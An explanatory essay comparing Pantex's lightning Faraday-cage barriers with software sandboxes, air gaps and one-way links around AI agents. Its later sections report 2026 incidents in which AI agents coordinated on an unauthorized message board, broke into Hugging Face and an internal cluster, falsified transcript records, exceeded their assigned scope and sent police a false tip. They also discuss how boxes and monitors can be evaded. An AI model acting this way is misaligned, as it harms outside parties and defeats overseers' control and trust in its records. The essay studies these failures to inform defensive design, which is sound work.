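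In a report on the plant's lightning risk, the Department of Energy (1999) gave priority to rooms where a weapon might be in a state that required the room, rather than the weapon's outer case, to act as the Faraday cage. It estimated that lightning strikes the assembly area about 2.2 times a year and a typical assembly room about once in 70 years.

A room makes a poor Faraday cage because it needs doors, water, air, power and telephones, and because contractors keep altering it. Pantex has repeatedly had to determine the condition of its barrier.

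### A cage of reinforcing steel

Pantex has two main kinds of assembly room. Bays are rectangular concrete rooms. Cells are round rooms under a thick layer of gravel, and crews use them for the stages at which a weapon with conventional high explosive is most exposed. Both are designed to limit the damage from an accidental explosion, so their concrete contains a lot of reinforcing steel.

That steel matters more than the lightning rods on the roof. Sandia's engineers used rockets to trigger real lightning and found that almost all the current flowed through the building's steel, even when the lightning struck a rod. The rods help prevent damage to the outside of the building but do little to limit the voltages inside.

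The Department's project team therefore accepted that the steel would carry the current, and built the protection around it in four parts:

1. The steel in the roof, walls and floor forms an imperfect Faraday cage.
2. Workers bond every metal pipe, duct and conduit to that steel, as close as possible to where it enters the room. A bond is a short conductor that keeps the pipe and the steel at nearly the same voltage.
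3. Surge suppressors limit the voltages between the wires that bring in power and signals.
4. Air or insulation separates the weapon from anything that could still carry a dangerous voltage.

Sandia's 1972 design put a switch in every conductor that entered the exclusion region. An assembly room needs its pipes and power while people are working, so Pantex leaves the conductors in place and gives the current an easier path into the wall. The first three parts limit how much current enters the room, and the fourth keeps that current away from the weapon.

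Many pipes probably touched the steel already, through wire ties and metal supports, but nobody could readily verify this, so workers installed a bond on each one. The team also refused to assume that an arc would jump somewhere harmless.

The fourth part is the weakest because it depends on people. In 1999 technicians had to keep the required distance posted on a placard in each room. During lightning warnings, they also had to suspend hoisting in most of the rooms.

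### The verdict of 1993

Sandia had first studied the rooms out of a narrower concern that lightning might surge along the power lines. Surge arrestors limit the voltage between the wires of a power line, but lightning can raise the voltage of all the wires together relative to other metal in the room. Merewether and Chen (1993), in *Evaluation of the Electromagnetic Effects due to Direct Lightning*, therefore calculated the highest voltage that could arise between any two points. They studied blueprints, visited the plant and picked the type of bay and the type of cell they judged to be worst.

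They calculated that a severe lightning stroke would produce 3 kV in the bay and 10 kV in the cell, and concluded that weapon assembly at Pantex was "extremely safe" from lightning. They had identified no safety problems, and their recommendations were meant to make assembly safer still.

Merewether and Chen listed four ways in which lightning could produce a voltage inside a room. Unbonded penetrations, such as pipes, could produce the highest electric fields, but they did not analyze these in detail because an unbonded pipe would obviously carry the outside field into the room. The voltages they reported therefore came from the other mechanisms, and their conclusion held only if the penetrations were bonded. They warned that nobody could judge a bond by looking at it, which made their recommendation to develop an instrument for testing bonds very important.

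Their report also describes Burghfield, the British assembly plant, where engineers connected the building's steel, the floor, the technicians and the weapon to one another, which keeps them all at similar voltages. Pantex instead kept the weapon and the technicians isolated from the building. Merewether and Chen considered both practices sound but wanted the two countries to document the technical reasons for them.

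### Assumptions that did not reach the operator

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent agency that Congress created in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at nuclear weapons sites. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In a letter of September 12, 1997, its chair, Conway (1997), passed on staff findings that the 1993 conclusions had rested on three assumptions:

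- The reinforcing steel formed a partial Faraday cage.
- Adequate bonds connected the electrical penetrations to it.
- The weapon stayed far enough from the walls and other metal that current could not reach it.

The second and third assumptions were not valid for most of the plant's facilities. Sandia had not fully communicated the assumptions to Mason & Hanger, the company that ran Pantex, and the company was unaware of their full implications. Merewether set them out in a memo to the company in June 1997, more than three and a half years after the report.

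That memo gave the lightning threat inside a room as 10 kV, the voltage that could drive an arc across a gap to the weapon, and 900 amperes, the current that could flow if something, such as an overhead crane, completed a circuit through the weapon. Both figures hold only if every conducting penetration is bonded to the cage where it enters.

The later Department of Energy report shows where a figure near 10 kV comes from. For a round cell of radius $r$, with steel bars a distance $s$ apart, the voltage along the walls is about

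$$V \approx \frac{L}{2\pi}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2r}{s}\right)\frac{dI}{dt},$$

where $L$ is the inductance of the steel mesh and $dI/dt$ is how fast the lightning current rises. With an inductance of 30.5 nanohenries, a radius of 18 feet, bars one foot apart and a current rising by 400,000 amperes per microsecond, this gives about 7,000 volts. Crowding of the current near the point of the strike adds another 5,700. The total is 12.7 kV, or 11.4 kV at the slightly slower rise that Merewether and Chen used.

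This calculation no longer matters if a pipe is unbonded, because the pipe's voltage can rise until the material between it and the steel breaks down. The Department assumed that concrete breaks down at 30 kV per centimeter, so a pipe surrounded by 5 cm of concrete could bring in about 150 kV, more than ten times the voltage from the walls.

Conway's letter also criticized the upkeep of the lightning protection system. The latest draft safety analyses did not treat the system as a safety control. Mason & Hanger inspected it visually once a year and electrically every 47 months, while the national fire code recommended visual inspections every 7 months and electrical ones every 14. The Department of Energy's explosives manual, however, required no more than the company was doing. Inspections would also have missed much of the problem, because the rods and overhead wires had little effect on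 the voltages inside.

At 2.2 strikes a year, lightning would have struck the assembly area about eight times between the 1993 report and Conway's letter. The Department's list of known strikes at the plant includes hits on a transformer and a wooden pole, and a grass fire, but no hits on an assembly room. The lack of a known hit on an assembly room is only weak evidence of safety, like the record of 32 weapon accidents.

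### Two rooms with higher voltages

The project team, with members from all three weapons laboratories, the operator and the Department, began work in October 1997. By April 1999 workers had bonded the penetrations in nearly all the rooms where weapons were handled. The team had also recalculated the voltages that would remain after bonding, and the new figures were far higher for the two types of room that Merewether and Chen had chosen as the worst.

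| Type of room | 1993 estimate | 1999 estimate, all pipes bonded | 1999 estimate, one unbonded pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bays from the late 1960s | 3 kV | 97 kV | 210 kV |
| Cells from about 1958 | 10 kV | 141 kV | 441 kV (provisional) |
| Cells from about 1985 | Not calculated separately | 13 kV | 156 kV |

The voltage in the bays came from a 52-foot slot in the electrical cage, where the roof's steel does not run continuously from one side to the other. The roof was built this way to protect people, with a line of weakness that lets it open and release the blast of an explosion. In another group of bays, where the longest slot was five feet, the estimated voltage was only 33 kV. Workers can lower the voltage by bonding across the slot, but by April 1999 they had done so in only two bays.

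In the oldest cells, no steel dowels join the floor to the walls. Merewether and Chen had found no bonding deficiencies in the drawings that would produce a significant voltage of this kind. But later tests suggested that the floor mesh was electrically separate from the wall steel, so that current had to cross the joint through concrete.

For a cell with a properly connected floor, the 1999 calculation came close to the 1993 one. For one of the oldest cells, the calculated maximum was 141 kV, preliminary Sandia tests indicated 121 kV, and Lawrence Livermore estimated 108 kV using a different method. The laboratories applied small signals to the building and scaled up the results by as much as a million times, which could miss effects that begin only at high voltage. Even so, the results agree well enough to suggest that the equations were sound and the 1993 description of the rooms was wrong.

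The team turned each voltage into a distance. If $E$ is the voltage that a centimeter of air can withstand, the required gap is

$$d = \frac{2V}{E},$$

with the 2 as a safety margin. For the 13 kV in the newer cells, the gap is about 3 cm. An unbonded pipe at 156 kV would require 57 cm, partly because the team assumed that air is less able to withstand this kind of voltage.

The larger distance would keep the weapon safe even if one or more bonds failed completely, so safety would not depend on knowing the condition of every bond. But it takes up working space, and in 1999 Pantex was enforcing distances that assumed all the bonds were sound.

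The team also considered a denser network of wires above the buildings to catch lightning, at a cost of about $3 million. It might have cut the voltage in one type of bay from 115 kV to about 31 kV, but some strikes could have missed the wires, and the rooms would still have needed bonds and insulation.

The Department called the risk "both real and manageable" and expected the plant's change procedures to preserve the barrier. Because the structure was now an official safety system, any new pipe required a formal review. According to the report, this review would ensure that workers bonded the pipe.

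### Tests fall behind

The calculated voltages still needed checking. Pantex divided its rooms into 14 groups and planned to test representative rooms from each. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2001) found that Sandia had tested only five groups between 1997 and 2000 and had delivered reports on two. The first rooms tested would need retesting in 2002, before most of the groups had been tested once.

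The work depended almost entirely on one person at Sandia, who also had other duties. Nearly half the lightning projects that Sandia led were behind schedule. The plant's new operator, BWXT, agreed that it should learn to do the tests itself but had no plan for doing so.

For nine of the 14 groups, the plant was relying on calculations that nobody had checked in the rooms themselves. Earlier tests had differed little from the calculations, so the delay did not mean that the distances were wrong. But the 1993 estimates had already shown that a room could differ badly from its description.

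The Board's staff also questioned the physics. Sandia had concentrated on arcs, which a gap can stop, but lightning current in a large air duct could also create a strong magnetic field, which crosses a gap and can drive current in nearby metal. Livermore had begun to study this effect, but the project had since largely neglected it. The staff wanted Livermore's tests restored, partly because nobody outside Sandia was checking the model behind all the protections.

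On a tour of five facilities, the staff also found five deficiencies in the lightning controls. Four were violations of rules that people had to follow, which supported the government's plan to replace such rules with hardware where possible.

### A clamp missing from the drawings

In February 2022 a member of the Board's staff noticed a disconnected clamp where a newly installed sprinkler pipe passed through the wall of a bay. The clamp was the pipe's bond to the Faraday cage, and the plant's safety case depended on it. *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending April 29, 2022* (Gurevitch, 2022) describes what CNS, by then the plant's operator, found when it looked for the causes.

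The drawings for the work did not show the bond. This omission contributed to inadequate supervision of the subcontractor, who did not stop when the extra work became apparent. Before the bay went back into service, CNS engineers walked through it to check the changes, but they concentrated on what the construction had directly altered and did not look at bonds.

According to the 1999 report, formal review was supposed to catch this kind of change. The review process had several stages, but an omission at the start weakened some of the later ones.

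Gurevitch does not identify the type of bay or estimate the voltage. An unbonded pipe would roughly double the worst voltage in the 1960s bays, from 97 kV to 210 kV, according to the 1999 figures. Harm would also have required a severe lightning strike while an exposed weapon was too close to the pipe. The risk at any moment was therefore probably small, but the plant's staff did not know about it.

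The same report describes a cell that lacked an isolator, a device that electrically separates a hoist and the weapon it holds from the rest of the crane. CNS had discovered this in April but could not install an isolator while a weapon was in the room. To finish work on the weapon, the plant used an insulating sling and required a two-hour window of clear weather before each lift. These were reasonable substitutes, although the weather check worked only if people carried it out.

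### Safe equipment with incomplete records

In two discoveries in 2026, by contrast, the protection was in place but the paperwork was wrong. Pantex uses powered equipment to move weapons precisely while taking measurements. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending February 6, 2026* (2026) reports that the current operator, PXD, found that its safety analysis did not include every feature that isolates the weapon from the equipment's power. PXD saw no need to restrict the work because the features had always been present and it checked the isolation every year.

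The second discovery concerned static electricity. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 17, 2026* (2026), technicians were already bonding themselves to certain weapon components before removing a protective cover. Bonding keeps the person and the weapon at the same voltage, but the safety analysis omitted this step. PXD determined that the omission meant a more serious outcome was possible than the analysis had allowed for, and made bonding a formal requirement.

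Neither case shows that a weapon was in danger, but the missing entries mattered because a later engineer might simplify the equipment, or a new technician might skip the bonding, without knowing that safety depended on it. The sprinkler bond had failed in a similar way. PXD found both gaps itself, which suggests that its engineers were checking the documents against the work. It was also in the middle of a multiyear effort to modernize those documents.

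### The review that stopped

Technicians also connect electrical testers to weapons during assembly and disassembly. The testers deliberately apply electricity to the weapon, and a fault could send the wrong amount. They also check that some of the weapon's safety components work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in a July 10 report that restricted access had prevented it from reviewing the testers.

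The Board's staff had begun the review by requesting 33 documents and meeting with plant personnel in January and Sandia's engineers in February. On March 11 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that makes the weapons, paused its support for the review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. By July it had not given an answer.

The Department explained its reasoning in a March 10 memo, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached to an April 29 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. In it, two senior officials told field managers to cooperate with the Board within its legal authority, but to refer doubtful requests to headquarters before providing anything. They argued that the Board was only an advisory body, that the Department had its own duty to protect health and safety, and that the law excluded "the safety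 of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions.

The Board replied in its letter that the memo left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The Board accepted that it does not oversee weapon design, but said Congress had meant it to oversee assembly and disassembly at Pantex.

The Board has the stronger argument about access, since the omitted sentence addresses it directly. The Department can still reasonably ask where the plant's safety ends and the weapon's begins, because a tester is plant equipment that also checks weapon parts. That uncertainty would justify a quick legal decision much better than a pause of several months.

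Wright had not replied to the April letter by July 10, more than a month after the Board's deadline. The Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported on July 15 that the Department had not immediately responded to its request for comment. By then four of the Board's five seats were vacant. On November 23, Neugeboren was still reporting on the wider dispute, in connection with the nuclear weapons site in Nevada (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

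The Department and its contractors still carry out their own checks, and the blocked review does not show that the testers are unsafe. But those checks had missed the loose sprinkler clamp in 2022, which the Board's staff found because they could enter the room and look at the wall.

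## Software sandboxes around AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so it can run commands, edit files or open web pages as well as produce text. A sandbox limits what those commands can reach. Developers use sandboxes mainly to protect the outside world from the agent, whereas an assembly room at Pantex protects an exposed weapon from the outside world.

### How a sandbox works

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a request to the operating system, which controls the hardware. A sandbox intercepts each request and either passes it on or refuses it, according to a set of rules. One common type, a container, gives a program its own view of the files and the network but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs a separate operating system inside it, so fewer parts are shared.

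An aluminum wall weakens a magnetic field because aluminum conducts electricity, whether or not anybody anticipated that field. But a sandbox is a program, so it stops a harmful request only if its rules cover the request and its code applies them correctly. Ordinary operating systems accept several hundred types of request, and a useful program needs many of them. A request that gets past a faulty check once will usually get past it again, on every machine that runs the same version.

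Agents need more openings than most programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. In a longer technical report, OpenAI lists a command line, a browser and a way to install software among the tools it wanted agents to have. Some tasks were supposed to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or downloads. Each of these services is a deliberate penetration of the sandbox.

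### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* stated the difficulty clearly in 1973. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, for example to calculate a tax bill, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program could write the data somewhere that another program can read. It could hide the data in a message it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. Or it could use a covert channel, a path that was not designed to carry information but can. For instance, a program that alternately works hard and idles changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can time the changes and read them as a code.

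The simplest way to confine a program is to prevent it from calling any other program, but few useful programs can work that way. Lampson's next rule was that any program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined too, because one that was neither would undo the confinement. Sandia's 1972 rule about conductors entering the exclusion region was very similar.

The customer could fix in advance what went into the remaining channels, such as the size of the bill or the load on the machine. This could take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the covert channels could carry, which applies the permitted-leakage rule to data instead of energy.

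### Could a box hold an advanced AI?

Lampson's untrusted program did whatever its author had written. From the early 2000s, writers on AI asked whether confinement, which they called boxing, would still work if the program could devise its own ways to escape and was perhaps more intelligent than the people confining it.

The best argument for boxing is that it does not require anyone to understand what the AI is trying to do. If the machine has no path to a power grid, the AI cannot create one, however intelligent it is. An imperfect box can still be useful, because it only has to hold the systems developers put in it, and a failed escape attempt gives them a valuable warning. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an AI restricted to answering questions. They judged it generally safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially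 dangerous, and saw confinement as something to combine with other precautions.

One objection to relying on a sandbox is that an AI could act through the people outside it. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a box that let no information out would be useless to its builders. But anyone who reads the AI's answers becomes a channel through which it can affect the outside world. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text conversations with people who were confident that they would never release it, and both released it. This is weak evidence about machines, because it involved only two volunteers and a human playing the AI, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations. Still, the demonstrations made it harder to assume that a determined gatekeeper is enough to contain an AI.

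The builders of a sandbox also have to find and close every dangerous gap, because the agent needs only one. Commercial pressure to add connections makes this harder, since each one makes the agent more useful.

Much of this debate concerned a superintelligence in a nearly sealed box. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 were far less capable, but those environments had far more openings, and the agents did not have to persuade a gatekeeper to let them out.

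### The isolation argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI and listed 16 arguments that developers might use. In the isolation argument, a developer has to establish two claims:

1. The AI system can affect the outside world only through a small number of channels.
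2. It cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through any of those channels.

The first claim is about penetrations, and the second is a version of the permitted-leakage rule.

Suppose an AI system only proves theorems, and the people outside see only whether a separate program has accepted each proof. It is difficult to see how one "yes" or "no" per theorem could cause a disaster. A system that can install software and use websites has many more channels to the outside, and the claim that it could not cause a disaster depends on everything that someone could do with a browser.

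Clymer and colleagues treat isolation as one of several control arguments, which assume that the AI system or its users will pursue the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to list those strategies and show that they fail. The assumption is usefully pessimistic, like Sandia's assumption that dangerous signals had already reached the barrier. But the red team has to be about as good as the AI system at finding strategies, a requirement that doesn't arise when the hazard is a short circuit.

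Each of the 16 arguments was rated on how soon developers could use it, the most confidence it could provide, and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. The isolation argument did well on the first two and badly on the third. No argument got full marks on all three.

Their example of an acceptable risk is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during a period of deployment. That is a thousand times Walske's limit of one in a million, though the two are not directly comparable because his limit applies to a single accident.

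The low rating for scalability has held up well. The high rating for practicality now needs qualifying, because a theorem prover is still easy to isolate, but the agents companies most want to build and test need many channels. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 showed how much this difference matters.

### OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can exploit software flaws. To see what the models could do at their best, it turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The sandboxes were supposed to provide protection instead. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work separately, but it let agents install software through a shared internal service.

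Both kinds of isolation failed. The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI.

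According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

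Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. Some refused, but of 533 agents active on the board as the attack developed, more than 90 percent joined.

These figures are approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and was able to remove confidential details. Also, in at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, a kind of falsification that Sandia's engineers did not have to consider with fires. The examples METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

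OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report:

- In mid-May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others began leaving notes of their own.
- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
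- On July 5, after the software service had failed under the load, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents with the break-in.

Hugging Face thus detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more instructive because people at OpenAI knew about the message board in June, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Pantex had a similar communication failure over its lightning assumptions.

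The first note also matters because a request for a file, though harmless alone, stays where other agents can find it and add to it, whereas a stray current too weak to fire a detonator disappears. An engineer trying to set a permitted leak between these agents would therefore have had trouble finding a safe amount.

OpenAI shut down the evaluation, restricted access to the model chiefly responsible and delayed other training. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not give the code access to the internet. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning, and for the most serious alerts staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the work is safe to continue, as the Drell panel wanted for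 nuclear weapons.

According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, although the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff had received a relevant alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than earlier detection.

### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

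On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be working in a closed environment, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. The models therefore did not need to break through a barrier to get online.

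In a later assessment, Anthropic argued that the models had stayed within a narrow scope. They kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents or hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop. To test whether the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Its model Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still carried out the attack.

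Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases that the company found in its own tests and everyday work. Its model Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got data that was behind an access restriction or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

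Anthropic had given these agents access to live websites and had not claimed to isolate them from the internet. It relied on limits in their tools, the websites' own restrictions and the models' judgment. These safeguards did not hold reliably either.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages led it to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip went through a web form, which carries very little data, so a limit on how much data the model could send would not have stopped it.

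Anthropic itself identified the tip, but took about two months to detect and report it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger at the delay. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems a fair assessment of the harm, but a company that takes two months to notice a false police report could also be slow to notice something worse.

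Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) adds that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

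### A fire does not search for the gap

An accident can expose a weakness in a barrier, as the breakup of a bomber over Goldsboro did when it mimicked a bomb release. Unlike an accident, an agent pursuing a goal can respond to a failed attempt by trying another part of the barrier, using what it learned from the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past a barrier. An accident is roughly one attempt. If 1,200 agents each make 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

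$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}200{,}000} \approx 70\%.$$

Repeated attempts also weaken the argument for two locks. Wolfgang multiplied two chances of one in a thousand to get one in a million, which is right for an accident that has to defeat both locks at once. An agent that can tell when the first lock has opened, and can keep it open, may work on them one at a time. On average it needs

$$\frac{1}{10^{-3}} + \frac{1}{10^{-3}} = 2{,}000$$

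attempts, where an accident that starts again from nothing would have to happen about a million times.

A stronglink blocks this strategy because it locks up after one wrong pattern. If each agent got only one attempt at both locks and could not share what it learned, 1,200 agents would have about a 0.12 percent chance of getting through. If they could share their progress and keep trying, 2,000 attempts would be enough, which is fewer than two per agent. The separation between OpenAI's agents therefore mattered as much as their separation from the internet, because the message board let one agent start where another had stopped.

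Real agents don't try things at random, so these figures probably understate how quickly a capable one would succeed. OpenAI concludes from the incident that groups of agents can find gaps and misconfigurations with "machine speed and comprehensiveness," and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

Test results are also harder to interpret. A capacitor that melts at 300°F today will melt at the same temperature next year. Three thousand sandbox runs without incident are evidence about the model tested, but a more capable model may find a gap in the same sandbox that the older one missed. Assured safety depends on a short list of physical stresses, and no comparable list exists for what an agent may try.

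Weapon designers left this kind of threat to guards and coded devices. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, used Goldsboro to argue for several layers of defense around AI, but sensibly took their detailed methods from cybersecurity, which has long dealt with opponents who look for weaknesses. However, their section on threats mainly considered people who attack or misuse AI models, and no person directed the attack on Hugging Face.

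An agent can, however, try to get past a barrier without being a dedicated enemy. The agents at OpenAI were looking for a better score, and the barrier was in the way. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Removing impossible tasks, or training agents to stop and report them, should therefore reduce attempts to get past the barrier. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test.

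That is a large improvement, but it doesn't close any gaps in the sandbox. Like the end of airborne alert, it only makes trouble less frequent.

### Stronger sandboxes and mathematical proof

Defenders of sandboxes can reasonably reply that the 2026 incidents involved poor sandboxes. A shared service had unknown flaws, a partner left a connection open, and monitoring did not cover the tests. Engineers know how to fix all three problems.

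Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for escapes in the transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that people had misconfigured some sandboxes and that models had made use of these mistakes, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

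The result is encouraging, but automated monitors did the searching and could have missed a subtle escape. The result also covers only tests inside Anthropic's own software, whereas the failure Anthropic disclosed in July happened in an environment it had set up with a partner. The configuration mistakes resemble the disconnected clamp at Pantex.

Anthropic has also built a classifier, a program that recognizes attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks such an action before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, much as a stronglink locks up after a wrong pattern. This keeps an agent from improving its odds through repeated attempts, provided that the classifier recognizes the first one. That is harder than a stronglink's job of accepting one pattern and rejecting everything else, because the classifier has to pick out harmful actions from an enormous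 variety of legitimate ones.

Formal verification offers stronger assurance. Engineers specify exactly what a program must and must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that its code complies, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including those no tester thought of, so an agent will not find a flaw that the proof has excluded, however long it searches. Among software methods, formal verification is the closest counterpart to the use of a material's melting point in nuclear weapon safety.

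The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers completed a proof of its main code in 2009 and later proved that it can keep programs from passing information to one another. The later proof does not cover information that programs pass by varying how long their actions take. In December 2025 the cloud provider Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on the company's newest processors, and said it had used formal verification to establish that isolation.

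Such proofs narrow the gap for the part of the barrier they cover. They assume that the hardware behaves as described and that the engineers specified the right property. They are also practical mainly for small programs. The verified part of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while the core of Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, has tens of millions. Engineers who want a verified barrier therefore have reason to keep it small, as Sandia did with its exclusion region.

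Even a perfectly verified sandbox would not have contained OpenAI's agents, because their main route to the internet ran through the shared software service, which the sandbox was supposed to let them use. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI would have had to trust that service completely or confine it as tightly as the agents. OpenAI worked with the service's developer to fix the flaws and also removed the service from the agents' research environment.

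## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on outgoing data

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that connected their sandbox to the outside. The most direct precaution is an air gap, which means the computer system has no network connection to any other. A one-way link is a little less strict, because its hardware lets data through, but only in one direction. Both depend on which cables and parts are physically present, so they resemble a weapon's energy barrier more closely than a software sandbox does. Some AI developers also limit how much data can leave their computers, which allows useful traffic but slows down anyone trying to steal data.

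### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap leaves no cable for software to send a signal through, and a programming error cannot create one. An inspector can check an air gap by tracing wires and looking for radio equipment, which is far easier than checking millions of lines of code. Sandia's 1972 design allowed conductors into the exclusion region if each one passed through a switch, whereas an air gap has no data conductors at all.

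An isolated computer still gives off radio waves, sound, heat and light. Researchers have shown that each of these can carry data out, though mostly slowly and over short distances. Governments therefore put some sensitive equipment in shielded rooms. The metal shielding blocks a computer's radio emissions in the same way that a weapon's metal enclosure blocks lightning's fields, and it has the same weak points at doors and seams.

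People and the things they carry are a bigger problem. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, but it got in on portable equipment brought from outside. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

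The air gap did make the attack harder. Nobody could control the software remotely once it was inside, so its makers had to build the whole plan into it beforehand. An AI agent on an isolated computer would not need such a detailed plan, because it could choose its next step based on what it finds.

### A link with no way back

When people outside need readings from otherwise isolated machines, a one-way link, also called a data diode, can supply them. In a typical design, an optical fiber runs from a light source on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so even an attacker who controls every computer on the receiving side can't send anything back through the link.

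The sending end of a one-way link has no receiver, so it cannot get the replies that most internet software uses to confirm that data has arrived. Engineers therefore need special programs at each end, which usually repeat the data or add extra bits for correcting errors.

The best direction for a one-way link depends on what needs protection. A link that only carries data out blocks commands from reaching the machines inside, but it doesn't stop secrets from leaving. A link that only carries data in keeps the secrets inside but can admit a malicious file. An AI developer who wanted to ensure that a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, never left the building would need the inward link, but then nobody outside could read the model's answers. Adding an outward link would let the answers out, but it would also restore the two-way connection.

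### One-way links at US nuclear plants

A one-way link that only sends data out makes sense at a nuclear power plant, because the main danger is a false command reaching a safety system. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a mild version of this problem in January 2003. A computer worm entered the company's network over a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall, which was supposed to screen incoming traffic. The worm spread to the plant's own network and disabled a display of safety readings for almost five hours, while the reactor was not running. Some of the company's network staff didn't know the line existed, a danger similar to that of an unrecorded pipe at Pantex.

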